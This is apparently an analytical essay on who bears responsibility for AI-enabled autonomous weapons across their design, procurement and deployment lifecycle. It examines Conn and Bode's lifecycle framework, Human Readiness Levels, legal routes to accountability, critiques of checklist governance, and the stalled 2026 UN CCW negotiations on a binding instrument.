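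The argument is weakest where it moves from control to accountability. A designer has a lot of control over what the system can do but almost none over where an army sends it, or against whom. A commander may not be able to change the software but can decide not to launch. The argument therefore gives a good reason to examine designers and buyers as well as commanders, but it doesn't show that designers and buyers bear a larger share of the blame.

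### Policy knots and Human Readiness Levels

Conn and Bode recommend that governments adopt the lifecycle framework and combine it with two tools from other fields. The first, from research on social computing, is the idea of a "policy knot", where policy, design and practice are so entangled that changing one affects the others.

Suppose a defence ministry requires commanders to verify every target. The designers respond by adding a confirmation button, and busy crews get used to pressing it without looking, which defeats the policy. Officials who spoke only to lawyers would never find out. Conn and Bode want policymakers, developers and users to stay in regular contact so that they notice such problems early. They don't say who should decide when these groups disagree, for example because crews want a faster screen and lawyers want a slower one.

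The other tool is a scale of Human Readiness Levels, which rates from 1 to 9 how ready a technology is for people to use. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published it as a standard in 2021, and the US Department of Defense adopted that standard in 2025. The levels parallel Technology Readiness Levels, NASA's scale of technical maturity. A system moves up the human scale as its developers evaluate it more fully with users in mind. If a targeting display rates 7 on the technical scale but only 4 on the human scale, perhaps because nobody has tried it with tired operators, the project manager can see that it isn't ready to move on.

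Conn and Bode call the levels "a proven framework", which is too strong. They cite initial research, reported by Sandia National Laboratories, which suggests that the levels improve the attention projects give to users. This isn't evidence that the levels reduce accidents. A high rating also doesn't establish that the intended use is lawful or identify who must answer for the system. The levels could still help an inquiry, since an official who sent a system with a low rating into combat would find it hard to plead ignorance.

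### Can the law reach a designer or a buyer?

Responsibility is hardest to establish under criminal law. A war crimes case usually depends on what the accused knew and intended. An engineer who chose training images six years before a strike did not know about that strike, and an official who bought a cheaper camera was probably trying to save money. A prosecutor might succeed against a developer who deliberately built a system to attack civilians, but most failures in design and procurement are not like that. Conn and Bode accept that governments may need new or updated law to hold people at these stages accountable, but they don't propose any wording.

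Under the law of state responsibility, a state can become responsible while it is developing or buying military technology, before any deployment. If it has broken international law, it has to stop, make reparation and, where appropriate, give assurances that it won't do the same again, even if no individual has been found guilty. But legal scholars have paid more attention to gaps in individual responsibility, and *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* describes state responsibility as relatively underexplored.

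The drawback of this route is that the state pays, while the official who ignored a warning may suffer no consequences. Contracts and military discipline could fill part of the gap. For instance, a ministry could require a supplier to disclose known faults and pay a penalty for hiding one. That would count as accountability in Conn and Bode's wider sense, but a contract protects the buyer, and the family of someone killed in a strike is not a party to it.

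Legal reviews of new weapons are another way to address responsibility. Lawyers tend to carry them out late in the acquisition process, when the ministry may have to choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of breaking the law. A lawyer who joins at the design stage can still get a sensor or a screen changed cheaply.

### Does shared responsibility excuse the commander?

Hundreds of people may contribute to one system, and after a disaster each can blame somebody else. Conn and Bode propose making someone responsible at every stage and documenting how knowledge passes between stages. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* similarly argues for clear lines of responsibility among the organisations that design and own a system. It also cites the scholar Merel Ekelhof's warning that trusting a process is different from exercising meaningful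 control.

Good records would help most where several explanations are possible. Suppose a recognition system mistakes a tractor in a forest for an armoured vehicle. If the testers never tried the system in a forest, an inquiry should look at them and at whoever approved their plan. If they found the weakness but the instructors left it out of the course, the inquiry should look at the instructors. If the commander knew about the weakness and attacked anyway, it should look at the commander. The inquiry would need records to tell these cases apart.

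People can also share responsibility without each being less responsible. A tester who conceals a defect and a commander who ignores an obvious warning can both be fully to blame for the same deaths. This is probably the best reply to the worry that sharing responsibility dilutes it.

Conn and Bode complicate the reply by writing that if users had too little training, or the data arrived too fast for them, it may be unreasonable to hold the operator "or even the commander" accountable, and that the blame may then belong to people at earlier stages. That seems fair to an operator who had no choice, but it gives commanders an incentive to ask less about a system so that they can avoid blame. The remedy would be to require commanders to find out a system's tested limits before using it, and to refuse it if nobody can supply them. IHL already requires attackers to take feasible precautions, so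 such a duty would have some legal basis.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, discusses command responsibility in a case where the time to authorise a strike "is measured in seconds". No commander can look into training data in that time, so the inquiry has to happen weeks or months earlier. This supports a lifecycle approach but does not excuse anyone from responsibility.

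Some writers would decide in advance who is responsible. Reed, in *Accountability for the taking of human life with LAWS in war*, starts from the principle that people should be able to hold other people to account for killings. She argues for "imputed accountability", to connect whether an attack was legal with who is culpable. A government could apply this, for example, by naming an officer who answers for a system however many others worked on it.

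Better data would not replace such a person. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute in Hawaii, separates traceability, which records can provide, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. It adds that human decisions in war have always been opaque, and that AI systems may leave a better record than a frightened soldier's memory. That is plausible for the information a system used, but less so for the reasons behind its recommendation.

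### The checklist problem

Bode, who co-chaired the research group, and Zena Assaad, who had helped to write the four-stage version, had both promoted lifecycle frameworks. In June 2026, they published a criticism of how others use the term, written with Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer, and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist.

Dorsey and colleagues wrote that engineers and social scientists mean different things by "lifecycle", and that these meanings lead to different kinds of governance. Delegates can therefore all support "lifecycle governance" while expecting different things from it. One may want better testing, while another may want planners to ask whether the military should use the system at all.

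They also warned that a framework can list stages without specifying any meaningful oversight. It may then make governance look responsible while doing little to prevent harmful uses. IEEE's framework runs this risk because a project team could produce a document for each of the framework's 45 combinations of stage and activity without ever giving the documents to anyone with the power to stop the project.

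Dorsey and colleagues' main remedy is documentation that starts in the planning phase. Organisations would record a system's intended uses and the assumptions behind them, how it was tested, where it performs badly, who is accountable and when people reviewed its output. After deployment, they would report incidents and reassess the system whenever someone modified it significantly. Dorsey and colleagues compare this with aviation, where such feedback is normal. They also want operators to help with planning, and developers to stay involved once the system is in use.

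Documentation is necessary, but it only partly answers the group's own objection, since completing a checklist also involves filling in documents. Aviation records work as well as they do because outside investigators can examine them and a regulator can ground an aircraft. Armed forces, however, keep much of their paperwork secret and often investigate themselves. Documentation provides oversight only if someone outside the project can see it and has the authority to block the project.

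### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States could create that kind of authority by treaty, but they have not agreed to negotiate one. The GGE's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was progress on a dispute that had lasted more than a decade, though the text is not law. The next month, 163 states voted for a resolution about AWS in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions carry political weight but don't bind states.

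The bigger test came at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

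States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This goes slightly further than the old mandate, which let the GGE draft only elements of an instrument. The GGE will continue until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a report in 日本時事新聞. Any state can block the recommendation.

Løvold favours a treaty and blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker deal to Russian opposition. Schwarz, one of the June critics, called the result a "damp squib" and questioned whether the CCW was still a viable place to negotiate.

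Supporters of a treaty want binding limits. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) also reports that campaigners count 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

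The opponents' aims are clearest from the changes to the draft. At one point the draft would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". That suits a government that thinks IHL already covers these weapons, or one that doesn't want new limits on weapons it is developing.

### Has the framework influenced governments?

The people behind the framework have had access to policymakers. Conn, Bode, Assaad and Dorsey were expert advisers to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an international panel that published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. Denise Garcia, who co-wrote the 2021 report, was one of the commissioners. Ideas can easily pass from one group to another this way, but these roles don't show which ideas, if any, the panel took from IEEE.

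Similar language is even weaker evidence that others have taken up IEEE's framework. Dorsey and colleagues point to lifecycle frameworks in the work of the GGE, the Global Commission and the General Assembly, but don't trace any of them to IEEE. The idea was in circulation before IEEE's framework appeared in 2024. The UN's disarmament research institute published a graphic in 2020 that followed human decisions from the political level down to the use of force. In 2022 the United Kingdom adopted a principle that *The UK's AI Principles* sums up as clear accountability with human control throughout a system's lifecycle. The US adoption of Human Readiness Levels doesn't count as uptake of IEEE's work either, since a different society wrote that standard.

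A government document that named the framework, or reproduced its nine stages and five activities, would be much better evidence. The AutoPractices Project's toolkit keeps the nine stages, but it comes from a university research team that included Bode and Conn.

### A complement to a ban, or a substitute for one?

Governments could use lifecycle measures, such as testing and training, as a reason to avoid a ban or treaty. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) comes close to this position. The ministry expected processes across the whole of defence to produce safe outcomes, and rejected "early self-imposed limitations" as likely to be arbitrary and soon out of date. The new UN mandate leaves room for such a result, because states could agree on an instrument that sets out good practices but is not binding.

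Conn and Bode neither call for a ban nor argue against one. Whether their approach could replace one depends on what the ban covers. Türk's proposed ban on weapons that target people would rule out building or using them, however thoroughly they were tested and documented. His other proposed ban, on systems that people can't adequately predict or control, would be unworkable without lifecycle measures, because someone would have to test each system, decide how much unpredictability is too much and repeat the work after every major update.

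Governments may also need a treaty if they are to keep to lifecycle measures. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European policy think tank cep, argues that Western reforms based on meaningful human control make strategic sense only alongside verifiable international commitments. A state that slows its weapons down while its rivals don't would be at a disadvantage. Inspectors could check the records that IEEE recommends, but only if armed forces let foreigners read them.
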